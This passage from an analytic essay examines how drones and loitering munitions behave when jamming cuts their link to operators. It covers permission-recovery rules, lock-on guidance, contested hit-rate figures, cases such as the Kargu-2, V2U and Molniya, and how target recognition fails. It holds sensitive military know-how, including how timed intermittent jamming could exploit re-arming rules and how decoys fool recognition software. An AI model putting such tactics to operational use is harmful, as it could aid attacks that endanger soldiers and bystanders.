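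- A restored permission would apply only to the evidence that earned it. If the target track or the position changed before the attack, the weapon would have to qualify again.
- Testers would attack the recovery process itself and record which permissions the weapon held at each moment, instead of checking only whether jamming fooled its target recognition.

He does not propose one waiting time for every weapon. A defensive gun facing a mass attack has to recover faster than a loitering munition near civilians.

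Tying a permission to its evidence addresses the kind of mistake that destroyed the MQ-9 in 2017, when the drone acted on a plan that had been valid for an earlier stage of the flight. But withdrawing the permission works only if the weapon can detect that something is wrong. A drone that receives steady, consistent but false satellite signals detects no failed condition, so the rule would not have stopped a spoofed drone from reaching Latvia unless an independent sensor contradicted the signals.

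### Permission flapping and hysteresis

Oktenli calls the repeated gain and loss of permission "permission flapping". It happens when conditions hover around a threshold. The standard engineering remedy is hysteresis, which means making it harder to enter a state than to stay in it. For example, a thermostat that switches a heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C avoids the repeated switching that a single threshold of 20°C would cause. A weapon could likewise lose permission when 20% of its messages fail to arrive and regain it only when the loss falls below 5%. The rule can also require the link to stay clean for long enough before the weapon regains permission.

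Suppose an enemy transmits interference for six seconds, stops for four, and repeats. If a weapon regains permission to attack at the first clean signal, it re-arms six times a minute and has permission 40% of the time. If it needs ten consecutive clean seconds, it never re-arms, because the interference always returns after four. But if the software added up clean seconds from separate gaps in the interference, the weapon would re-arm 28 seconds after the first burst began.

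The second pattern in the table shows what happens when the enemy transmits for just one second in every ten.

| Recovery rule | Permission with 6 s on, 4 s off | Permission with 1 s on, 9 s off |
|---|---|---|
| First clean signal | 40% of the time | 90% of the time |
| 3 clean seconds in a row | 10% of the time | 60% of the time |
| 10 clean seconds in a row | Never | Never |

An enemy might want the weapon to re-arm, and could pause its interference while a decoy is in view or while the weapon is over the wrong people. A long waiting time makes this harder but not impossible. If the enemy learns that the weapon re-arms after ten seconds of clean signal, it can pause for 12 seconds and have the weapon armed for two seconds at a moment of its choosing. This is a good reason to ask not only for a period of clean signal but also for independent confirmation or a new decision by the operator.

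### The safe-zone objection

If interference takes away a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy can jam continuously and create a safe zone. Oktenli raises this objection and gives two replies. The first is that leaving permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming and only lets the weapon attack on poor evidence. This is a sound reason not to ignore the interference, but it does not show that the safe zone would fail, because the enemy still avoids being hit when the weapon withholds its attack.

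His second reply is that the weapon should keep a minimum set of functions, which he calls a "degraded-mode floor". It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, observe, track a target, move to a better position, relay data or return to base. A drone that has photographed a column of vehicles can carry the pictures out of the jammed area, and artillery can then fire at the column if it has not moved. Relaying data is less useful, since the same jamming may block the relay until the drone has left the area. A drone that can only observe also does not meet the need of people who must have the column stopped within the next minute.

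Slow recovery also makes the safe zone easier to maintain. Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can cost less and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, and sees this as a reason to wait before restoring permission. But the wait also helps the enemy, who under a ten-second rule can keep the weapon disarmed by transmitting only a tenth of the time, as the table shows.

A new decision by the operator could shorten the wait, but not by enough in this example. An operator who needs seven seconds to understand the scene, plus 0.4 seconds for the link, could renew permission 7.4 seconds into a nine-second gap. Permission would end again when the next burst began 1.6 seconds later, after the munition had flown about 45 metres at 100 km/h. A dive from 500 metres takes 18 seconds at that speed, so at least one burst would interrupt it. Designers could keep permission in force through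 a brief burst, but the weapon would then continue its attack during the burst on evidence that is insufficient under Oktenli's rule.

Oktenli offers no test results, so nobody yet knows how often such a rule would prevent a mistaken strike or a justified one. How much a force gives up by allowing the safe zone depends on its other means of attack. Fibre-optic drones can still attack inside the zone, as can shells aimed at known positions, and a jammer that transmits for long enough reveals its location. A commander operating near a town may accept that some targets will escape, but a ship's crew facing incoming missiles cannot. This difference supports Oktenli's view that recovery rules should vary with the weapon and the mission.

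As an exception, his degraded mode would let a weapon keep attacking some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed about them. This would deny the enemy part of the safe zone, but the weapon would be attacking with nobody in contact, and protection for bystanders would depend on how well those sensors can tell one target from another.

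## Locking on to a target before contact is lost

If the operator marks a target while the radio link still works, a drone can finish the attack after the link fails without selecting a target itself. The operator flies the drone to the area by radio, finds a vehicle in the camera image and marks it. Onboard terminal guidance then steers the drone into that vehicle.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes a demonstration by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot found a moving truck in a magnified part of the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over flying. The drone in the intercepted footage mentioned earlier worked similarly. Euromaidan Press reports that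 a menu prompted the pilot to confirm the target, and that about six seconds later the label on the screen changed from "Aim" to "Attacking".

### Following a mark and recognising an object

When the pilot marks an object, the software stores an image of that patch of the picture. In each new frame, it searches near the patch's last position for the closest match and moves the mark there. It also updates the stored image, because the object's apparent size and angle change as the drone approaches. The autopilot steers using the mark's position in the frame. This cycle repeats many times a second until impact, without a radio link.

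A pilot can keep control of a drone after it locks on to a target. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) describes a first-person-view drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance, whose operator can move the aim point or correct the attack for as long as the link lasts. Once the link is lost, the operator can no longer change or stop the attack.

Following a marked object is a different task from recognising it. A simple tracker only compares one picture with the next, so it would follow a tank, a tractor or a patch of road equally well. Recognition software is trained on many labelled images of trucks, tanks and other objects, and can then label a truck it has never seen before. It can suggest objects for the pilot to mark or, in a more autonomous weapon, pick one itself. Even a correct label gives only the type of object. One Ukrainian system that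 CSIS describes sorts what it detects into categories that include infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, but the label "minivan" does not show whether the vehicle is carrying soldiers or a family.

Newer terminal guidance uses some target recognition, but only to keep track of a target that a person has already marked, or to find it again. A tracker that relies on a set of pixels can lose a truck that drives into shadow, because the pixels change. The Kyiv Independent counts the ability to recognise a target through shadows and tree lines among the biggest improvements in The Fourth Law's software.

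### The link has to last until the lock

Terminal guidance is useful only if the pilot can bring the drone close enough to mark the target before jamming breaks the link. Reports of this distance vary. DroneXL (2026), summarising a New York Times profile of The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, reports that the drone flies about the last 400 yards by itself, and that the company's specification is 500 metres. 24 Канал gives a distance of up to a kilometre for the Kolibri. CSIS reports an average of 1 km in combat and 2 km in ideal conditions.

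CSIS adds that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. If the jammer reaches 300 metres, a pilot who locks on from 500 metres would keep the link for the next 200 metres, or about seven seconds at 100 km/h. The drone would then fly the last 300 metres on its own in about 11 seconds. By the earlier estimate, even an operator with a steady link could not stop the drone in the last 39 metres, so the jammer removes about nine seconds in which someone could have called off the attack.

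A stronger jammer defeats the method. In the earlier example, a jammer beside the target broke the command link 2.6 km from the target, which is farther than any of these lock ranges, so the drone would have lost contact before the pilot could order it to lock on. Some drones have a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed area until the pilot regains contact on the far side. This helps against jammers spread along the front line, but not against a powerful one next to the target.

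### What the hit rates measure

According to CSIS, onboard guidance raises the share of attacks that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from interviews rather than a trial, though CSIS says that interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. An attack counted as successful if the drone arrived within what operators call a "reasonable radius", so that it would probably strike the tank or trench but not necessarily at its weakest point.

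Similar figures appear in the Kyiv Independent, 24 Канал, the Christian Science Monitor and RBC-Ukraine, which relays a report by Le Monde.

| Figure | Who supplied it | What counted as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% without guidance, 70–80% with it (CSIS) | Ukrainian military and company interviewees | Arrival within a "reasonable radius" |
| 20% before, 80% after (Kyiv Independent) | Azhnyuk, citing preliminary results from one brigade | Reaching the "end target", with no further definition |
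| First 10 launches all hit (RBC-Ukraine) | Test data on The Fourth Law's module | Hitting the designated target |
| Results two to four times better (24 Канал) | The manufacturers | No definition and no test method |
| 30–50% for most units, 10% for some new pilots, about 80% expected with AI (Christian Science Monitor) | A Ukrainian official speaking to Reuters in July 2024 | No definition; the 80% was a prediction |

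The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the five rows concern one company's product and the official was predicting 80% before the Ukrainian military had bought such drones in any quantity. Ten hits in ten launches is encouraging, but a weapon that hits 80% of the time would do that in about one in nine series of ten launches. None of the figures comes from a comparison in which the same crews attacked the same kinds of target, under the same jamming, with and without guidance.

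The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without guidance. For them, a rate of 70 to 80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times higher, less than the three- to fourfold improvement CSIS gives in general. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) relays a claim that AI makes even inexperienced operators up to four times more effective, which is consistent with less skilled pilots gaining more. In *Forbes* (Euromaidan Press, 2025), a National Guard drone commander who gave his name as Michael said that a skilled pilot with good equipment could reach 80% unaided, and that his unit's few tests of the software had been inconclusive.

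Jajcay's flight statistics offer a rough check on the CSIS figures. His team hit its target on 43% of flights and lost 31% to enemy jamming. If onboard guidance had enabled every jammed drone to hit its target and explode, the success rate would have been 74%. That is within the range CSIS gives but only 1.7 times the original rate, and it assumes that the pilots had always found the target before losing the link. Terminal guidance probably makes a large difference where jamming begins close to the target. The claimed three- to fourfold gain is believable for novices but doubtful for good crews.

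These figures also don't show how often a drone struck something other than what its pilot marked, which is the error that matters most to bystanders. A failed attack might have hit an empty field or the wrong vehicle, but both are counted as failures in a success rate.

### Doubts in 2025, wide use in 2026

A few months after the CSIS study, the Institute for the Study of War published a much less optimistic assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025). It found that neither side was using AI drones at scale by early June 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". He said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but that crews struggled to bring quadcopters within range of a target. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise targets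 500 metres away.

Soldiers made similar complaints in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. He found it most useful when the target was already burning. The article also says that a company sold cheap kits in 2024 without training anyone to use them, and that many units then lost interest.

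The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. CSIS's interviewees, several of whom made or sold the guidance, described what it achieved when it worked, while Stepanenko judged how much it had changed the war. In 2024 Ukraine had begun buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of nearly 2 million, or about 0.5%. The manufacturer's remark about 500 metres is harder to reconcile with an average lock range of 1 km. Cheap cameras and exaggeration by sellers may each explain some of the gap.

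By 2026 the technology had spread widely. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range first-person-view drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The number of Hornets and the claim about AI both came from one unnamed defence source.

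The Fourth Law's customers grew from more than 50 Ukrainian units in April, according to DroneXL, to more than 70 in December. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) also reports that hundreds of thousands of drones carry the two merging companies' products. That total includes both cameras and guidance modules, so the number of drones that can finish an attack alone must be smaller. Russia uses onboard guidance too. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had an autonomous guidance system.

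Axe argues that this shift "largely solved" the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay. He has a good case for fixed-wing drones, on which Stepanenko's source said the guidance already worked, but he overstates it for short-range drones. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The Guard probably wouldn't need so many of them if software had solved jamming.

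Even so, in June 2026 Ukrainian crews were still flying their drones manually until the last part of an attack, Valle reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026).

### The Switchblade 600

The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition made by the American company AeroVironment. According to Just Security, earlier versions had terminal guidance that could pursue a selected target after losing the data connection. Operators still did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive.

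With both the Switchblade and a Ukrainian drone that has locked on to its target, a person has looked at the particular object and decided to attack it. Because of that human decision, such a weapon would normally count as semi-autonomous under the US definition. Once the link fails, the operator can no longer call off the attack and, in most cases, could not see a reason to do so if one arose.

### A civilian, a surrender and the wrong truck

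Soldiers have long used weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells. The gunner of a fire-and-forget missile such as the American Javelin locks on to a tank before firing, and the missile then steers itself. Euromaidan Press reports that an engineer at the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics called drones with onboard guidance "a poor man's Javelin". If the comparison holds, a drone locked on to its target raises no new problem of control.

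Suppose that a civilian walks up to the marked truck after the link has failed. Ordinary tracking software cannot detect the civilian, and the truck looks much the same with someone standing beside it, so the drone continues its attack. A shell or a Javelin would also continue. The drone may even be the safer weapon, because its pilot saw the truck from a few hundred metres away about 15 seconds before impact, whereas a shell may be in the air for a minute or more after its crew last had news of the target. A designer could add a program that looks for people near the target and breaks off the attack, but people would then live or die because of its mistakes, and enemy soldiers could trigger it by standing beside their truck.

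The comparison with a shell is weaker when people surrender. If the truck's crew climb out with their hands up, the drone will still hit the truck and may kill them. A shell would too, but people rarely have the chance to surrender to a shell because they do not see it coming. A drone is slow and noisy enough for them to notice, and they may expect its pilot to be watching. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. Soldiers on the ground cannot tell whether an approaching drone still has a pilot who can see their raised hands, or has lost its link, in which case no one can accept their surrender.

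Tracker drift is worse because it also destroys the part of human control that a lock is supposed to preserve. Suppose the marked truck passes behind trees and a similar truck comes out. If the software moves its mark to the second truck, the drone will attack an object that nobody chose. Object recognition may not prevent this, since both are trucks, and it could raise the software's confidence in the wrong one. With a working link, the pilot could see the mark jump and correct it.

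Stepanenko describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Breaking Defense reports that an independent analysis the following month suggested the Russians had switched off the Lancet's AI guidance. The footage shows that a drone can lose its lock on a target, but not how often this happens.

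A drone with a drifting tracker flies accurately towards the wrong object. An artillery shell cannot make this kind of mistake. It may land off target, but its errors scatter around a place its crew chose, and the crew can allow for the scatter in advance. A homing missile is a fairer comparison because it can also switch targets, but it usually has less time to do so. A missile flying at 200 metres a second covers 2 km in ten seconds, while a drone flying at 100 km/h takes 72 seconds.

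### Why a longer lock changes the comparison

The pilot's decision is based on what the scene looked like when the link last worked. The more time passes between that moment and impact, the farther away a bystander can start and still reach the target.

| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact at 100 km/h | How far a person could walk | How far a car could drive at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 14 s | 20 m | 200 m |
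| 1 km | 36 s | 50 m | 500 m |
| 2 km | 72 s | 100 m | 1 km |

At 400 metres, a careful pilot can check for pedestrians within 20 metres of the truck before locking on. At 2 km, the pilot would have to check within 100 metres, an area 25 times as large, with a poorer view. The tracker is also more likely to drift to another object during the longer flight. If the chance of this were 1% in each second (an invented figure), the chance of it happening before impact would be about 13% over 14 seconds and just over 50% over 72 seconds.

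These times assume that the target stays still. If a truck is driving away at 60 km/h, a drone following it at 100 km/h gains only 11 metres a second. From a kilometre behind, the drone needs 90 seconds to catch up, and by then the truck has travelled 1.5 km and may have left an empty road and entered a village. A shell would have landed on the empty road, because its crew chose a place as well as a target. The drone's pilot chose only the truck, so the location of the explosion depends on where the driver goes.

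The comparison with a missile in flight is therefore sound for a lock of about 15 seconds on a stationary vehicle, apart from the risk of drift. It is weak for a long chase, and weaker still for a munition that can pursue a vehicle for several minutes. Designers could make the drone break off if it has not struck within a set time after losing contact. A 20-second limit would allow an attack from 400 metres on a parked truck but cut short the 90-second chase. Some drivers would escape by staying ahead of the drone until the time ran out, but the enemy would gain much less than if every locked drone turned away as soon as its link failed.

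## Selecting targets without contact

A drone that has locked on to a truck is attacking something its pilot chose, but a weapon can also select the target itself. People give the weapon a description of a target, and its software searches for something that fits and attacks it. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls this description a "target profile" and says that the user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

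Descriptions can be narrow or very broad, so the important question is how much a person settled before contact ended.

| What a person fixed | Example of an instruction | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| One object | That truck | Where the truck is from moment to moment |
| A particular group | Those ten tanks | Which of the ten to hit |
| A class of object in an area | Any air-defence radar in this valley in the next two hours | Whether an object belongs to the class, and which one to hit |
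| Anything hostile in an area | Any enemy in this wood | Who or what counts as an enemy |

By the US definition, a weapon is semi-autonomous with either of the first two instructions and autonomous with either of the last two.

### Parked bombers and moving tanks

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones also carried software that could correct their course if they lost the signal, identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact. An operator could therefore have chosen a row of bombers and let the software pick one.

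That account describes what the drones could do, but it does not establish how many lost their link or whether any then picked an aircraft unaided. An airfield is also an easy place to rely on such software, because parked bombers don't move, and if the software picks the second bomber in a row instead of the first, it still hits something a person chose.

Tanks are harder. In Noah Tan's hypothetical case, a brigade selects a tank formation, but the formation has scattered by the time the brigade's swarm arrives, 20 minutes after the sighting. Suppose there were ten tanks and each drove away at up to 15 km/h. They could be anywhere within 5 km of where the brigade last saw them, an area of about 79 square kilometres. Suppose five tanks of the same model from another unit are also in that area.

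The brigade selected ten particular tanks, and that choice still stands after they scatter. But the drones can't carry it out, because a tank that was in the formation looks the same as one that wasn't. If ten drones attack ten of the fifteen tanks at random, they will on average hit six or seven that the brigade selected and three or four that it did not. The chance that all ten drones hit selected tanks is about one in 3,000.

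A person's selection of particular tanks lasts only while those tanks are continuously observed. If a scout drone follows three of the ten tanks into a wood and keeps sending their positions to the swarm, a person has still selected those three. The drones cannot distinguish the other seven from any other tanks in the area, so attacking them means attacking a class of object. Jamming makes this more likely because the scout sends its updates by radio. Tan thinks hunting for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement even if the drones stayed inside a set search area. He is right, because a boundary limits where mistakes can happen but does not show which tanks were in the formation.

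Nobody gave the swarm a broader order to attack whatever enemy tanks it found, though a commander might argue for one because the other five are worth as much as the original ten. The brigade approved an attack on a formation in one place, but tanks looking for cover go to woods, farmyards and villages, where there may be more bystanders and the software's view is worse. The brigade could have told the swarm to attack only if several tanks were still together near the original position, and otherwise to return, but the tanks would then have escaped the attack by scattering.

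### The Harpy

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that dates from the 1980s, searches for a class of object, air-defence radars. A crew launches it from the ground into an area where it can circle for up to nine hours. It scans for radar transmissions and dives on any air-defence radar it finds. Soldiers often switch their radars off to hide them, but the Harpy can keep circling until they switch them on again. It needs no link to an operator, so an enemy cannot stop it by jamming communications.

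Its target profile is unusually narrow. In a Verge article that Rešlová also reproduces, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. But a radar's transmission does not reveal who is standing next to the radar, and nine hours may have passed since a person last considered the area.

The Harpy's ability to select targets is not in serious doubt, and its manufacturer advertises it as an autonomous weapon. Bode and Watts note, however, that it remains unclear whether any force has operated such weapons in an autonomous mode.

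### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a 7 kg Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target. It relies on a camera and image-recognition software, and its manufacturer, STM, has advertised it for use against people as well as vehicles. It became famous in 2021, when a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya the year before. In that fighting, forces of the Turkish-backed Tripoli government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

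The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The wording is weaker than newspapers suggested when they treated it as the first report of robots hunting people on their own. The "or" leaves open which weapons made the attacks. "Without requiring" a connection describes what the weapons could do, and an operator may have been connected throughout. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) adds that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. The panel reported significant casualties among Haftar's forces, but Jack McDonald of King's College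 London noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use. It is also not obvious that jamming had forced the operators to do without a link, because the jamming that the panel described came from the Kargu-2's own side and disabled Haftar's drones.

Hakan Güleryüz, then STM's chief executive, said that the Kargu-2 could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed a button. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), Turkish military sources confirmed that the drone had been used in combat in Libya several times, but said it had flown autonomously only to the target area, where operators on the ground decided on each strike.

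STM's denial that the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously may well be true, but its denial that the drone could do so is hard to believe. Bode and Watts found that STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the UN panel's report, and afterwards said that the operator fully performed every strike. They think the company changed its language but not the weapon. Demir, a Turkish official quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, but accepted that the capability was technologically possible. The Kargu-2 could probably select its own targets in 2020, but nobody has shown that it did so in Libya.

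### The V2U and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Better evidence comes from Russia's war in Ukraine. According to Just Security, Russia began using a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous. Stepanenko describes a Russian drone that is probably the V2U. A Ukrainian specialist saw six of them on 18 May 2025, with wings in different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. The drone reportedly navigates by the look of the terrain, then detects, classifies and selects a target without an operator's authorisation for the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six.

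These accounts rely on Ukrainian officials and specialists, but Russian officials make similar claims. In Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026), the deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov says that Russia is paying special attention to AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves. He had just mentioned interceptor drones, so he may have meant weapons that hunt other drones.

The strongest physical evidence comes from a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which Kramer investigated for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). A Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and experts say that people programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane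 tanks.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the reasons for thinking that no pilot was involved:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted any radio signal.
- Each of the drones that investigators examined contained a small Nvidia computer costing a few hundred dollars.
- The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts found terrain images for navigation, and code showing which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

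Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers, which Nvidia identified as its own. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone, so the account of what was inside it depends on Ukrainian officials. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering. The code is the crucial evidence on whether the software was selecting targets, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either.

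How much the software selected is debatable, because it depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, people chose it and the software only picked the point to hit. If each tank or pump was a target, people chose an area and a class of object, and the software chose which one to hit. The second description fits better, since the software had learned to recognise propane tanks in general and no person had marked a particular tank at the station.

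The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. Misidentification by the software did not cause the three deaths. A pilot with a working link might have steered clear of the wall or broken off the attack, but the Molniya had no command link for a pilot to use or for Ukrainian jammers to attack.

### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, says that, despite the marketing, "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on board the weapon. It says that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

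Different definitions partly reconcile the two statements. Just before the first, CSIS sets a demanding standard, under which a person gives the weapon a goal and the weapon plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. The US directive requires only that the weapon can select and attack targets by itself. A V2U that works as Ukrainian intelligence describes would meet the directive's definition but might fall short of the CSIS standard.

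But CSIS does not distinguish between the two meanings. It calls the V2U "fully autonomous" in the same passage where it says that nobody has achieved full autonomy. The claim about the V2U is part of an argument that the United States must start experimenting at once, and a strong claim about Russia helps that argument. Kateryna Bondar, one of the paper's two authors, was more careful in August, when she told Kramer that the Nvidia computer was the best proof that Russia was "experimenting" with autonomous AI.

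Her wording fits the evidence best. Russia is probably using weapons in combat that select their own targets, but as an extended trial. Even 50 launches a day would be about 1,500 a month, when Ukraine alone was using more than 200,000 drones a month. The trial may since have grown. In September 2026, *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026) quoted the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that both the V2U and the new Molniya were autonomous and that Ukraine did not yet use the technology on a large scale. The article appeared in RT, a Russian state outlet with an interest in publicising such an admission, but Beskrestnov advises the Ukrainian side and had no obvious reason to flatter Russia. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* reported in November that Ukrainian intelligence was also describing Russian cruise missiles that could search for and choose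 their targets.

### Everything in an area

Ukraine has run its own trials. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, says in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that a drone that chooses targets without a radio connection has taken part in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but is not in mass production. Meduza adds that no deaths were reported from those strikes.

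An earlier Ukrainian trial came close to the broadest instruction in the table. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist that his drones flew to the front in 2024 in what he called "Terminator Mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that there was no connection and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that the trial used ten drones near Bakhmut and that two Russian soldiers reportedly died.

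If this is accurate, people set the area and the software had very little to decide, because anything it detected there was a target. That instruction is tolerable only where everyone present is an enemy fighter, and the drones could not detect if that stopped being true. The account comes from a manufacturer who has an interest in telling it, because he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous final targeting. He says his company has not repeated the trial.

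### Weapons that wait for approval

Some weapons may be able to select targets but are not allowed to attack without a person's approval. Anduril says its Altius is one of them. Just Security says that the Altius 600 and 700, linked by Anduril's Lattice software, can recognise and track targets and coordinate a hunt as a swarm. This is evidence of a capability, but there is no sign that anyone has used it without approval.

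Jamming may prevent an Altius that has found a tank from receiving permission to attack, which would give its operators a strong motive to remove the need for permission. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, call this kind of ability "latent" and warn that a side may eventually use it to gain an advantage. They quote the head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". The company has a commercial interest in that claim, and Bode and Watts caution that much of the public information about these weapons comes from the companies selling them.

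How easily a force could drop the requirement depends on whether it is set by a standing order or built into the software. A commander can change a standing order in an afternoon. A software lock that front-line crews cannot alter would last longer, though the manufacturer could remove it in an update. Outsiders would struggle to notice either change. As Kallenborn told The Verge, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

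### How recognition fails

When software selects targets across a large area, even a low error rate can produce many false targets. A hypothetical program might detect 90% of tanks and mistake one in every 200 other objects for a tank. On a parade ground with ten tanks and 20 cars, it would find nine tanks and probably mislabel no cars. In a district with ten tanks and 2,000 cars, tractors and sheds, it would find nine tanks but also label about ten other objects as tanks, so more than half of the objects it labelled as tanks would be something else. This is a reason to keep the search area small when nobody is checking the results.

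A decoy fools the software by matching the features that the software uses to identify targets. An inflatable tank has the shape of a tank, and a program trained only on shapes has no basis for rejecting it. A person watching the video might notice that the decoy has left no tracks in the mud.

Smoke hides part of the object, so the program has to classify it from the visible part. Such programs typically score how closely each object resembles those they were trained to recognize, and the designer sets the score needed for an attack. Raising that threshold makes the weapon less likely to attack a half-hidden tractor but more likely to skip real tanks in smoke.

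Unfamiliar terrain is more dangerous because the scores become unreliable. Americans for Responsible Innovation explains that a program trained in one region can give confident but wrong answers in another, without any warning. Its example is the Pentagon's image-analysis system, Maven, which was trained mostly on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the United States used Maven to follow refugee movements at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it was of little use until satellite images of Ukraine were added to its training data. Maven's analysts could see that the results were poor and had time to fix them, but the crew of a drone with no link has no such opportunity.

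An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape led a program to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and Kallenborn mentions a study in which changing a single pixel drastically altered the result. These experiments show that such tricks are possible, but not that they would work on a moving drone that sees an object from many angles. Published figures on how often weapons choose the wrong object in combat are lacking. The closest thing to a field result is the Ukrainian manufacturer's complaint, cited in Stepanenko's report, that first-person-view cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

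The risk is greatest when the intended targets are people. Of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts studied, 14 have people among their intended targets and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas, though most are supposed to need an operator's approval. Beskrestnov says that Russian software can recognise a soldier by detecting a weapon. A rifle is easier to detect than a person's allegiance, but a soldier may still have one while surrendering or lying wounded. From above, a farmer carrying a long tool might also look like a soldier with a rifle.

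### Errors that nobody sees

When a pilot sees on video that a drone has hit the wrong vehicle, the crew can report the mistake so that others can avoid repeating it. If no video returns, the crew knows only that the drone has not come back. They cannot tell from the launch site whether it destroyed a tank, burnt out a tractor or crashed in an empty field, and any recording on board will probably be lost in the explosion.

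When a drone loses contact with its operator, someone else has to find out what it hit. A second drone may film the strike if its link works. The enemy may report civilian deaths, but the attacker may not believe the report. The details of the Zaporizhzhia strike are public because some of the drones failed to explode and landed among people who could read their code. Kokhanovskyy's drones sent back no pictures, so the report of two dead soldiers must have come from another source. The attacker would have needed that same source to learn of a civilian death.

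CSIS says that Russia is "learning from every engagement" with its autonomous weapons. For a drone without an antenna, this can be literally true only if something else observes each attack. Inspecting a sample of strike sites would help, but the sample must be large to give much assurance. If a force inspected 20 sites and found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The sites it could inspect might also be those where targeting was easiest, in open ground and away from the jamming.

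Every drone in a production run carries the same software, so all of them can make the same mistake, whereas a pilot who misjudges a scene gets one strike wrong. If the software mistakes a certain model of farm truck for a rocket launcher, 50 drones launched in one day could all attack farm trucks before anyone learns what the first one hit.

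## What law and policy require when communications fail

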